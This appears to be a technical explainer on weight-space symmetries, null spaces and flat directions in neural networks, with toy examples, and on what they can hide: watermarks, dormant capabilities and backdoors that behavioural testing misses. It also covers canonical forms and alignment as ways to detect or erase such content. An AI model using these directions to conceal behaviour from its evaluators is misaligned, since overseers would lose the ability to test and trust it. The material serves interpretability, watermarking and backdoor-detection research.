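# Directions in neural network weights that barely affect outputs: what can be hidden there and what can detect it

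## What does it mean for a change in the weights to have no effect?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit example data. Many different settings of the weights give the same outputs, so a trained network usually has many inert directions, along which its weights can move while its outputs stay the same or nearly the same.

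Inert directions matter for the security and oversight of AI models because changing the weights along them has little or no effect on ordinary behaviour. An owner can use these directions to write an identifying mark into a model. For the same reason, a model could have an ability or a harmful behaviour that testing does not reveal.

### Weights, layers and the function they define

A network processes its input in layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its activation. This function is often relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the output.

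In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of replacing it. The vector that accumulates these additions is called the residual stream.

A network's weights determine the function it computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes this as a map from weight settings to functions, in which many weight settings can map to the same function. A change in the weights has no effect if the new weights map to the same function as the old ones. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that definitions of "no effect" still differ in which quantity must stay fixed and over which inputs.

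The obvious quantity to hold fixed is the loss, the average error that training tries to reduce, but it is too coarse. A network that fails on the first half of a test can have the same loss as one that fails on the second half. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore compare outputs directly. Their behavioural loss is the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network, with weights θ, and those of the original, with weights θ*, over a dataset D of n inputs:

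L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ*)‖², summed over every x in D

It is zero only if the two networks agree on every input in D. A value of zero implies nothing about inputs outside D.

### Three grades of inertness

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units is enough to show the differences:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
h2 = relu(x2)
output = 2·h1 + 3·h2

On the input (1, 1) the output is 7, and on (1, 0) it is 2.

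Some changes to the weights, called **symmetries**, preserve the output on every possible input, so testing the network on inputs cannot detect them. One example is swapping the two units, so that relu(x2) comes first with output weight 3 and relu(x1 + x2) comes second with output weight 2. This reorders the weights without changing the sum. Another is doubling h1's input weights and halving its output weight. The two changes cancel because relu(2z) = 2·relu(z), and any other positive factor works as well. Zhao and colleagues count both examples among the standard symmetries. Transformers have these and several more.

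Some symmetries that are exact in exact arithmetic become very good approximations on a computer, because computers round numbers. In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied reorderings, rotations and rescalings together to a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA, which stores its weights as 16-bit numbers. This changed just under 1.8% of the predicted tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

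**No effect on a given dataset (null space).** Now suppose x1 = x2 in all the data. Adding t to h1's first input weight and subtracting t from its second gives h1 = relu((1 + t)·x1 + (1 − t)·x2). When both inputs equal a, the sum inside the relu is 2a for every t, so the output doesn't change on the data. On the input (1, 0), however, the output goes from 2 to 2(1 + t) for any t above −1, so t = 10 gives 22.

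The same adjustment works for the weights into h2, so one linear dependence in the data gives two directions in which the weights can change without affecting the outputs on that data, one for each unit that receives the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues state the general rule that each linear dependence among a layer's activations over the dataset gives as many such directions as the next layer has units.

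Every symmetry preserves the outputs on every dataset, but a change that preserves the outputs on one dataset need not be a symmetry, as the input (1, 0) shows. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026), a study of networks that generalise long after they have fitted their training data, divides the null space of the training set into two kinds of direction. Both leave the training predictions unchanged, but only the first kind changes predictions on other inputs from the same population. The second kind keeps predictions fixed on almost every input in the population. It can still change them on inputs that the population never produces, and someone who wants to hide a behaviour can choose such an input.

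Kim also warns that a direction can appear to have no effect at one point but change the output a finite distance away. For example, if a unit contributes c·relu(a·x1) and both a and c are zero, changing either weight alone has no effect. Raising both to s adds s²·relu(x1), which is zero to first order in s but noticeable once s is large.

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured how much freedom a dataset leaves beyond the symmetries, using small relu networks they trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On 10,000 training images, the inert directions made up 16% to 64% of the dimensions of the second and third hidden layers late in training. In a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, rescaling supplies only 384 directions, one per hidden unit, whereas 16% of the weights in one of those layers is about 2,600. The measurement assumes that every unit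 stays on or off as it was for each image, so it is guaranteed only for changes too small to switch a unit on or off.

When Lanzillotta and Hofmann added another 10,000 images of digits, 93.8% to 99.0% of the inert space in the hidden layers remained inert, and with images of pure noise the average was 98.9% or more. For small digit classifiers, a null space computed on one dataset is therefore a fair guide to other inputs, unless someone has chosen those inputs carefully. Hiding content takes only one direction from the few per cent that did not remain inert, and one input on which that direction changes the output.

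A **flat direction** is one in which changing the weights has almost no effect on the output. Suppose we give the toy network a third unit, h3 = relu(x1), with an output weight of 0.001. Doubling h3's input weight from 1 to 2 moves the output on (1, 1) from 7.001 to 7.002. A step of the same size in h1's first input weight moves the output by 2, which is 2,000 times as much. The behavioural loss squares these changes, so it differs by a factor of four million. Whether a direction counts as flat therefore depends on how much change in the output we tolerate and how far we move the weights. A step of 1,000 in h3's input weight would shift the output by a full unit.

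In practice, there is no sharp boundary between null and flat. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the activations of real networks are never exactly dependent. If x1 and x2 in the toy data differed by 0.01, the change with t = 1 would move the output by 0.02 wherever h1 is active. The activation function also matters. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no exact null space beyond numerical error with GELU, a smooth relative of relu, but they could extract a similarly large approximate one by setting a threshold.

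Weight changes that each have almost no effect can add up to a noticeable one. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method for correcting facts stored in a language model while protecting its other knowledge. The method represents that knowledge with a matrix of activations and projects each weight change onto the matrix's null space, so that the product of the two is zero. In tests on Llama 3 8B, *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the protected knowledge still shifted, increasingly so as edits accumulated, and often by more than under methods without the projection. This happened because the null space used was only approximate. How far a trained network's weights can change with almost no effect depends on the curvature of its loss.

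### Three kinds of hidden content

The grades of inertness describe directions. The content someone might put in those directions falls into three kinds, depending on what it takes to reveal it.

In the toy network, the order of the two units can record one bit without affecting the outputs, with h1 first for "0" and h2 first for "1". A real network has far more units, so their order can record many more bits. Fernandez and colleagues propose that a company distributing a model give each recipient a differently reordered or rescaled copy, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. A mark that someone deliberately writes into a model for later proof is called a watermark.

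Reading information hidden in such a change requires white-box access, which means access to every weight. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, will learn nothing about it. The reader also needs the original weights for comparison, and the copy may have changed since it was made. Training a large model from scratch costs so much that few organisations do it. Others start with a finished model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised dataset.

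Weights can encode a dormant capability, meaning a computation that doesn't affect the output until some weight changes. Suppose we add a unit to the toy network with input weights (7, −4) and output weight 0. While the output weight is 0, no input makes the output reveal what the unit computes. If we raise that weight to 1, the output on (1, 1) rises by 3. *Ghosts in Neural Networks* (Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda, 2021) proves a much stronger version for an idealised network with a continuous infinity of hidden units. Such a network's weights can encode a sequence of functions without affecting the output, and for each function there is a particular weight change that makes it the output, though an arbitrary change may not.

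A harmless case in real language models comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget chosen material. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried several unlearning methods on Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. One method lowered accuracy on the chosen material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Brief fine-tuning on the same material raised it back to about 77%. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored some of the lost accuracy, though more slowly. The model could have relearned the material in the first case, but the recovery from unrelated text is hard to explain unless the weights had kept part of it.

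A **backdoor** is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Activating it requires no further change to the weights. The null-space change with t = 10 is a small example. A tester whose inputs all have x1 = x2 sees only normal outputs, but the input (1, 0) produces 22 instead of 2. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes backdoors, which need a specific input from the attacker, from the dormant behaviour it studies, which a user's own fine-tuning activates.

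A symmetry preserves the output on every possible input, including a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoor cannot consist of a symmetry alone. A backdoor changes the output on its trigger, and it appears to have no effect only if nobody has tested an input that sets it off. Someone could still use a symmetry to disguise a backdoor, for instance by shuffling the units so that the altered weights are harder to line up with the original ones, but the shuffling does not change the network's behaviour.

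Behavioural testing cannot find a mark made purely of symmetries or a capability that the current weights disconnect completely from the output. It can find a backdoor, but only if the tests include the trigger or something close enough to it. There are formal proofs about whether someone who holds all the weights could do better.

These categories are based on mechanism, so changes made for the same purpose can fall into different ones. Fernandez and colleagues note that some owners use a backdoor as a watermark. They train the model to give particular answers to secret inputs, and later prove ownership by showing that it gives those answers. This kind of watermark does affect outputs, and the owner can check for it without access to the weights.

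## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same?

Most exact symmetries of a neural network work the same way: one weight matrix changes the numbers it passes on, and the next matrix changes them back. Take two layers that compute W2·σ(W1·x) from an input vector x, where σ is the activation function. Multiplying W1 by an invertible matrix M, and W2 by its inverse M⁻¹, gives

W2·M⁻¹·σ(M·W1·x)

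The two changes cancel if σ(M·z) = M·σ(z) for every vector z, because M can then be moved outside σ, where its inverse cancels it. Zhao and colleagues derive several of the standard symmetries from this condition. Any invertible M works if there is no activation function between the two matrices, but adding one leaves far fewer choices.

### Hidden units

An activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before applying it gives the same result as reordering them afterward. M can therefore be any permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector. A layer of h units has h! orderings, and all of them compute the same function.

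With relu, M can also multiply each unit by its own positive number, as in the toy network. The S-shaped function tanh does not scale this way, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so M can flip the sign of any unit.

Each transformer layer contains a block of hidden units called an MLP. Many recent language models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices instead of one:

output = W_down·(silu(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

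Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to relu. Reordering the units is still a symmetry. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (Horoi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same permutation must apply to the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down.

Rescaling W_gate can't be cancelled out in W_down, because doubling the input to SiLU doesn't double its output (silu(1) is 0.73 and silu(2) is 1.76). The output of W_up doesn't pass through an activation function, so multiplying one unit's row of W_up by c and dividing its column of W_down by c leaves the function exactly the same for any nonzero c, including negative values.

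Rotating the hidden units is not a symmetry either. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to make models easier to store in fewer bits, points out that W_down can absorb its half of such a rotation, but the weights cannot absorb the whole rotation. This is because the other half would have to pass backwards through the gate.

### Changes of basis inside an attention head

An attention head lets each token draw on information from other tokens. It computes a query W_Q·x, a key W_K·x and a value W_V·x from each token's vector x. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query q and the other's key k. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O.

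Since no activation function acts on the queries or keys, M can be any invertible matrix. With ᵀ for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, the change is

W_Q → M·W_Q and W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K

and the score stays the same:

(M·q)ᵀ·(M⁻¹)ᵀ·k = qᵀ·Mᵀ·(M⁻¹)ᵀ·k = qᵀ·k

For example, if q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 4), the score is 3 + 8 = 11. If M adds the second entry of the query to the first, q becomes (3, 2). The matching change turns k into (3, 1), and the score is 9 + 2 = 11 again.

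Values and outputs have a separate symmetry of the same kind. For any invertible N, the change is

W_V → N·W_V and W_O → W_O·N⁻¹

A weighted sum of the vectors N·v equals N times the weighted sum of the vectors v, so the inverse of N in W_O cancels it. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives both symmetries for rotations. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the query-key symmetry for any invertible matrix.

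**Rotary position encoding** (RoPE), which many current models use to represent token order, removes most of the query-key freedom. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The score becomes qᵀ·R·k, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The change of basis in the example above is no longer a symmetry, because it changes the score when the relative rotation is 90 degrees. The original key (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which gives a score of 2. The changed key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which gives a score of 3 with the changed query (3, 2).

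With RoPE, a change M to the query and key weights remains a symmetry only if M commutes with every position rotation R, meaning that applying M and R in either order gives the same result. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that M must then treat each pair of entries separately and can only rotate and scale it, which leaves two free numbers per pair. A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs, so its query-key symmetry has 128 dimensions instead of 128² = 16,384. The value-output symmetry keeps all 16,384 because RoPE does not change the values.

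Ignoring this restriction can reduce accuracy. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tested a training method that accounts for a network's symmetries. On a small task with rotary attention, final accuracy was 0.977 when the method used only the rotations that RoPE allows and 0.955 when it used unrestricted ones.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The heads in a group must then use the same changes of basis, which further reduces the freedom to change the weights without changing the function.

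Some older models add a fixed vector b, called a bias, to every key. Without RoPE, b can take any value without changing the function, because it adds the same amount, q·b, to all of a token's attention scores, and adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax output. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) lists this among the symmetries that its software for analysing network weights does not represent.

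### Exchanging whole heads

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads leaves the function unchanged as long as their query, key and value matrices move together with the matching blocks of the output matrix. In grouped-query attention, query heads can be reordered within a group, and whole groups can be reordered, but a query head cannot move to another group by itself.

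Reordering attention heads can make the weights of two equivalent models look unrelated. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), this reordering lowered the cosine similarity between matching attention weights from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

### Rotating the residual stream

The symmetries so far are local to one layer, but one symmetry acts on the whole network at once. Before each block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step adjusts its scale. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain:

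RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x)

A rotation or reflection Q preserves a vector's length, so rms(Q·x) = rms(x). But RMSNorm's gains can scale each coordinate differently, so applying Q before the norm can give a different result from applying it after. We can move the gains into the next matrix W by multiplying each column of W by the matching gain and setting every gain to one, which leaves the output unchanged. After this step, RMSNorm(Q·x) = Q·RMSNorm(x).

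Rotating the residual stream by Q changes every matrix that writes to it, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, from W to Q·W. Every matrix that reads from the stream changes from W to W·Qᵀ, and the rotation cancels because Qᵀ·Q is the identity. Every layer has to use the same Q because each layer adds its result to the stream, and Q·x + Q·y = Q·(x + y). *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, derives this symmetry for a standard transformer.

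*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are left in place, the only changes possible in general are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, which gives 2^d·d! equivalent versions for a stream of width d. Coordinates whose gains match in every normalisation step could also be rotated among themselves, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. LayerNorm, an older version that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows reordering, but signs can only be flipped for all coordinates together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, which allows full rotations again.

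Sweeney also checked these rules on seven models using 32-bit arithmetic. Permitted changes moved the models' raw output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its scores by 105.8.

### The two factors of a LoRA update

LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it, the product of a tall matrix B and a wide matrix A:

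W + B·A

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of r = 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Nothing stands between the factors, so for any invertible r × r matrix M

(B·M⁻¹)·(M·A) = B·A

This gives r² = 256 free dimensions among the update's 131,072 numbers. Merging the update into W removes this freedom, because only the sum of W and the update remains.

An update must also use the same coordinates as the model it is added to. Sweeney reordered the residual stream coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, flipped the signs of some of them, and applied the same changes to a LoRA update for classifying film reviews. Accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 before the changes. Reordering the update without flipping its signs reduced accuracy to 0.523, about what the model scored without the update.

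### How much freedom a real model has

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm and RoPE, has a residual stream of width 4,096 and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads of dimension 128 and a gated MLP of 11,008 hidden units. Each layer has 4 × 4,096² attention weights and 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 MLP weights, so all 32 layers together have about 6.48 billion weights.

| Change | Calculation | Freedom in the whole model |
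|---|---|---|
| Value-output change of basis | 32 × 32 × 128² | 16,777,216 dimensions |
| Query-key change of basis, with RoPE | 32 × 32 × 128 | 131,072 dimensions |
| Rescaling W_up against W_down | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 dimensions |
| Moving gains into neighbouring matrices | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 dimensions |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 dimensions |
| Order of the hidden units | 32 × log2(11,008!) | about 4.22 million bits |
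| Order of the heads | 32 × log2(32!) | about 3,765 bits |

The number of dimensions in the value-output changes of basis is about 0.26% of the number of weights in the layers. All the continuous symmetries in the table have 25.9 million dimensions in total, or 0.40%. The query-key changes would add another 16.6 million without RoPE. The value-output changes would have only 4.2 million dimensions if each layer had eight value heads instead of 32.

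Reordering the hidden units differs from the other changes because the possible orders are discrete. One layer has 11,008! orderings, so choosing one can record about 131,900 bits (log2 of 11,008!). The 32 layers together can record about 528,000 bytes. Stored at 16 bits per weight, the layers take up about 13 gigabytes, some 25,000 times as much. Reordering moves the stored numbers without changing them, so the message survives rounding. The other changes require calculating new weights, which the computer has to round.

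Exact symmetries therefore give far less freedom, relative to a model's size, than the data-dependent directions Lanzillotta and Hofmann found in small digit classifiers, but half a megabyte is still enough to hold a long text.

### Hidden symmetries

The symmetries above exist for all values of the weights, but others exist only for particular values. In the toy network, the unit with input weights (7, −4) has output weight 0, so its input weights can take any values without affecting the function. When two units have identical input weights, their combined output weight can also be divided between them in any proportion without affecting the function.

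Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, studied symmetries of relu networks beyond reordering and rescaling, which they call hidden symmetries. They describe four ways in which these can arise:

- A unit in a later layer is off for every possible input, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two units in neighbouring layers are never on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
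- A later unit turns a range of different values into zero, which erases distinctions that earlier weights had created.
- The activations of a layer never leave a flat subspace, so the next layer's weights can change in directions outside it. This is like the earlier example with x1 = x2, except that here it holds for every input.

For an example of the second case, suppose a network has one input x. Its first layer computes a = relu(x) and b = relu(x − 2), and a unit in its second layer computes relu(1 − a + w·b). The unit b is on only when x exceeds 2, where 1 − a is below −1. For any w up to 1, the second-layer unit stays off whenever b is on, so w has no effect. At w = 2, however, the second-layer unit turns on for every x above 3. Changing a weight can therefore have no effect over a wide range of values and still change the function outside that range.

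To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues counted the independent ways small weight changes could alter a network's function. If this number, the functional dimension, is as large as reordering and rescaling allow, the network probably has no hidden symmetries. They estimated it from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each weight, at many random inputs. They tried 5,000 random weight settings for each network shape.

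| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Each percentage is the share of networks with full functional dimension. Hidden symmetries became more common with depth and less common as the input and hidden layers widened together. When the input was fixed at five numbers, widening only the hidden layers made these symmetries slightly more common. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that depth makes units more likely to be always off or later layers more likely to erase distinctions. They suggest that increasing width and input dimension together makes two neighbouring units more likely to both be on for some input.

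These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages don't apply to language models. SiLU is also never exactly zero over a range of inputs, so the first three mechanisms can't occur exactly with it. But units with zero output weight and duplicate units can occur with any activation function.

### When the list is complete

For some simple networks, mathematicians have proved that if two networks compute the same function, their weights must be related by the known symmetries. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that, under known conditions, a tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips. For relu networks with a single hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two units switch on and off at the same boundary.

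There is no such general result for deeper ReLU networks. Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, random weights have some chance of producing a network without hidden symmetries. In any network with at least one hidden layer, random weights also have some chance of producing hidden symmetries.

Tran and colleagues proved that swapping heads and changing bases within them are the only weight changes that leave a single attention layer's function exactly the same, with or without RoPE. The proof assumes that the matrices have full rank and that the heads compute different scores. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions, but a weight matrix edited by hand can violate them.

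It is less clear whether all the symmetries of whole transformers have been found. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete list covering all the layers of a deep model, but *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete characterisation for standard transformer designs, including those with RoPE. Even a complete general list would not cover symmetries that exist only at exceptional weights.

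### Invariants and canonical forms

A symmetry changes individual weights but leaves certain combinations of them unchanged. The product W_O·W_V is the same after any value-output change of basis, and without RoPE, W_Qᵀ·W_K is the same after any query-key change of basis. An invariant is a quantity that no symmetry of the network changes. These products are invariant only under changes inside the head, since rotating the residual stream alters them. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes rewriting a transformer's computations entirely in terms of quantities that do not depend on the choice of basis.

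Another approach keeps the ordinary weights but converts them to one standard version, called a canonical form. For relu networks, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a procedure that puts the units in a fixed order and scales each unit's incoming weights to length one, adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate. The toy unit with input weights (1, 1) and output weight 2 becomes (0.71, 0.71) with output weight 2.83. The rescaled version, with input weights (2, 2) and output weight 1, is converted to exactly the same numbers.

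For pairs of matrices that matter only through their product, the choice depends on which symmetries the form should remove:

- *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) removes a single scaling factor by giving the two matrices the same overall size. If they had the same size before someone rescaled them, this restores the original weights exactly.
- *Weight-Space Physics* (2026) removes every change of basis by turning the first square block of one matrix into the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a LoRA update, this means multiplying A by the inverse of its first r × r block, provided that the block is invertible, and changing B to match. Any further change of basis would spoil the identity block, so only one version is left.

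Converting a model to a canonical form erases any message, such as a watermark, that exists only in the choice among equivalent versions. It does not remove every weight that has no effect on the outputs. For example, the toy unit with output weight 0 would remain, with its input weights (7, −4) scaled to length one. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have different canonical forms.

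### Lining up two networks

A canonical form deals with one network at a time. Alignment is the search for the symmetry that brings one network's weights as close as possible to another's.

Comparing activations works very well if the two models differ only by a symmetry. Sweeney reordered the residual stream coordinates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and flipped some signs, then recovered every position and sign by comparing activations on the same text. For TinyLlama, a smaller model, 22 tokens of text were enough. A method that ignored sign flips found only about half of the positions in the larger models. Shuffling the coordinates therefore does little to disguise a copy from someone who has the original.

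Models fine-tuned from the same base usually need little alignment, because fine-tuning leaves most coordinates where they were. Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates stayed in place in descendants of Qwen2.5. This may explain why alignment brings only small gains when combining related models. For example, Horoi and colleagues transferred reasoning ability between two descendants of Llama 3.1 8B by adding a weight difference. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 63.3% without alignment and to 64.4% with it. Their alignment method also allows any rotation of the queries and keys, and some of these rotations change the function in a model with RoPE, such as Llama.

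Zhang and colleagues had similarly mixed results from averaging the weights of fine-tuned language models. Alignment raised one model's score at recognising names from 27.5 to 31.3, but left several other scores unchanged. Simple averaging of two image transformers gave 7.6% accuracy without alignment and 10.2% with it, on a ten-class test where guessing gives 10%.

Networks trained separately from different random starting points are much harder to align. The usual test mixes the weights of networks A and B in proportions t and 1 − t and measures how far the loss L rises above the same mixture of their two losses:

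barrier = the largest value, for t from 0 to 1, of L(t·θA + (1 − t)·θB) − t·L(θA) − (1 − t)·L(θB)

A barrier near zero means every mixture of the two networks works about as well as the networks themselves. Earlier research achieved this for some image classifiers by reordering hidden units, but reordering alone was not enough for transformers.

Theus and colleagues added rotations of the residual stream. For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.69. Matching the weights directly reduced it to 0.36, and adjusting the alignment on training data reduced it to zero. For two six-layer language models, the same steps reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 1.57 and then to 0.41. The adjustment on data mainly changed the rotation and left the order of heads and hidden units almost unchanged. Because this adjustment searched directly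 for mixtures with a low loss, a zero barrier shows that the two networks can be mixed, but they may still compute different functions.

When Tran and colleagues retrained only the first attention layer from new random weights, alignment produced low barriers across image and language tasks. In six-layer models, matching the order of the heads without aligning the matrices inside them left 41% to 96% of the original barrier, while the full method left about 7% to 12%. When they retrained the whole model, they found low barriers only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet, a large image collection, or on three large language datasets, even after an extensive search over head orders and random starting points.

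Sweeney's comparison of separately pretrained language models suggests the same thing. Sweeney found no reordering with sign flips that matched the whole residual stream well enough to predict activations on new text, either between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 or between two versions of TinyLlama. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had stable partners. The known symmetries may not account for the differences between such models, but a better alignment might still exist. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best possible.

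## What can sit in directions that the data never reaches?

Exact symmetries account for only 0.40% of the dimensions in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The weights can vary in far more directions if the outputs only have to stay the same on a particular dataset.

### Counting the unused directions

An m × n weight matrix W turns a vector a of n activations into W·a. A change ΔW to the matrix doesn't affect the outputs on a dataset if ΔW·a = 0 for every activation vector a that the dataset produces.

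This requires each row of ΔW to be perpendicular to all of those vectors. If the vectors span r dimensions, each row can still vary in n − r dimensions, so the m rows allow m(n − r) independent changes.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and suppose that the third entry of every activation vector is the sum of the first two. The activation vectors then span two of the three dimensions, and only multiples of (1, 1, −1) are perpendicular to every activation vector. The formula gives 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 free changes, one per row. Adding 5 times (1, 1, −1) to the first row and −2 times to the second gives a matrix W′ with the rows (6, 7, −5) and (−2, −1, 5).

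| Activations | W gives | W′ gives |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 1, 2) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (6, −2) |

The outputs differ only for (1, 0, 0), whose third entry is not the sum of the first two. Multiplying the added rows by a thousand would leave the other outputs unchanged. Such changes can go into several layers at once, because each layer still passes on the same activations for the data.

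In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, each W_down matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activation vectors, which span at most 1,000 dimensions. Changes along at least 4,096 × 10,008, or 41 million, of the matrix's 45 million dimensions therefore have no effect on the model's output for that text. More text can only reduce this number, and once there are 11,008 tokens the activations may span every dimension, leaving no exact null space. *BetaEdit* reports that the large samples researchers use for model editing typically leave no exact null space.

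The weights can still change somewhat in directions where activations are very small. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the weight change possible at a fixed loss is inversely proportional to the size of the activations.

Most large models are trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do not help to reduce the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this pushes the weights in unused directions towards zero, so that the network ignores activations of a kind that never occurred in training. In the example, the smallest matrix that gives the right outputs on the data has the rows (0, 1, 1) and (2/3, 5/3, 7/3). Large weights in an unused direction would be surprising after long training with weight decay, but someone could add them afterwards.

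### Three sources of zero curvature

Bushnaq and colleagues describe dependent activations as one of three sources of freedom in the weights. All three show up in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction.

At the original weights θ*, the behavioural loss is zero and cannot go lower. For a network with one output and a dataset of N inputs, a small step v therefore gives

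L(θ* + v) ≈ (1/N) · Σ (g(x)·v)², summed over every input x

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The curvature along v is zero exactly when v is perpendicular to g(x) for every input, which means that v changes none of the outputs to first order.

An earlier blog post, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), used the same idea to count directions. N inputs give N gradients, which span at most N dimensions, so a network with P weights has at least P − N directions of zero curvature, and more if the gradients are linearly dependent. A commenter pointed out that the link between these gradients and the Hessian of a training loss holds only under further conditions, such as a squared-error loss. The behavioural loss meets these conditions by design.

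For a single matrix W inside the network, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is b_i·a_j. Here a_j is the activation entering column j, and b_i is the backward gradient, meaning how much the output changes when the sum computed by row i changes. A small change V to the matrix therefore moves the output by

bᵀ·V·a

**Dependent activations** make this zero when V·a = 0 for every input, as in the worked example. They give m(n − r) zero eigenvalues.

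**Dependent backward gradients** allow a weight direction V to have no first-order effect on the output, which happens when bᵀ·V = 0 for every input. For example, if the later layers use only the sum of two units, adding any amount to one unit and subtracting it from the other has no effect. If the backward gradients span s of the m dimensions, there are n(m − s) such directions. Some of these overlap with the directions left free by dependent activations. If the activations span r of the n dimensions, the two kinds together give at least mn − rs zero eigenvalues, counting the overlap once. In the worked example, four of the six dimensions would be free if later layers used only the sum of the two outputs.

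Bushnaq and colleagues warn that zero curvature from dependent backward gradients does not always mean that weights can change without affecting the output. For the earlier unit whose input and output weights are both zero, for example, the curvature is zero for both weights, but raising them together changes the output. The local learning coefficient, a measure of flatness, accounts for such higher-order effects.

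**ReLUs that fire on the same inputs** allow a combined change to two layers. The toy network from the first section computes 2·relu(x1 + x2) + 3·relu(x2). If x1 and x2 are positive throughout the data, both units are always on and the network is simply adding up multiples of its inputs. We can add t times the first unit's input weights to the second unit's:

h2 = relu(t·x1 + (1 + t)·x2)

This raises the output by 3t·(x1 + x2), and lowering the first unit's output weight from 2 to 2 − 3t cancels the increase. The combined change doesn't affect any output in the data, so it gives another zero eigenvalue. With t = 1, the input (1, 1) still produces 7, but on (2, −1), where the original second unit is off, the output goes from 2 to −1.

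A group of q units that always switch on and off together gives q² free directions if their input weights are linearly independent. Only q of these are the ordinary rescalings that every relu network has. Similarly, if two attention heads attend to the same tokens throughout the data, part of what one head carries can move to the other. For heads of dimension 128, this gives 2 × 128² = 32,768 free directions per pair.

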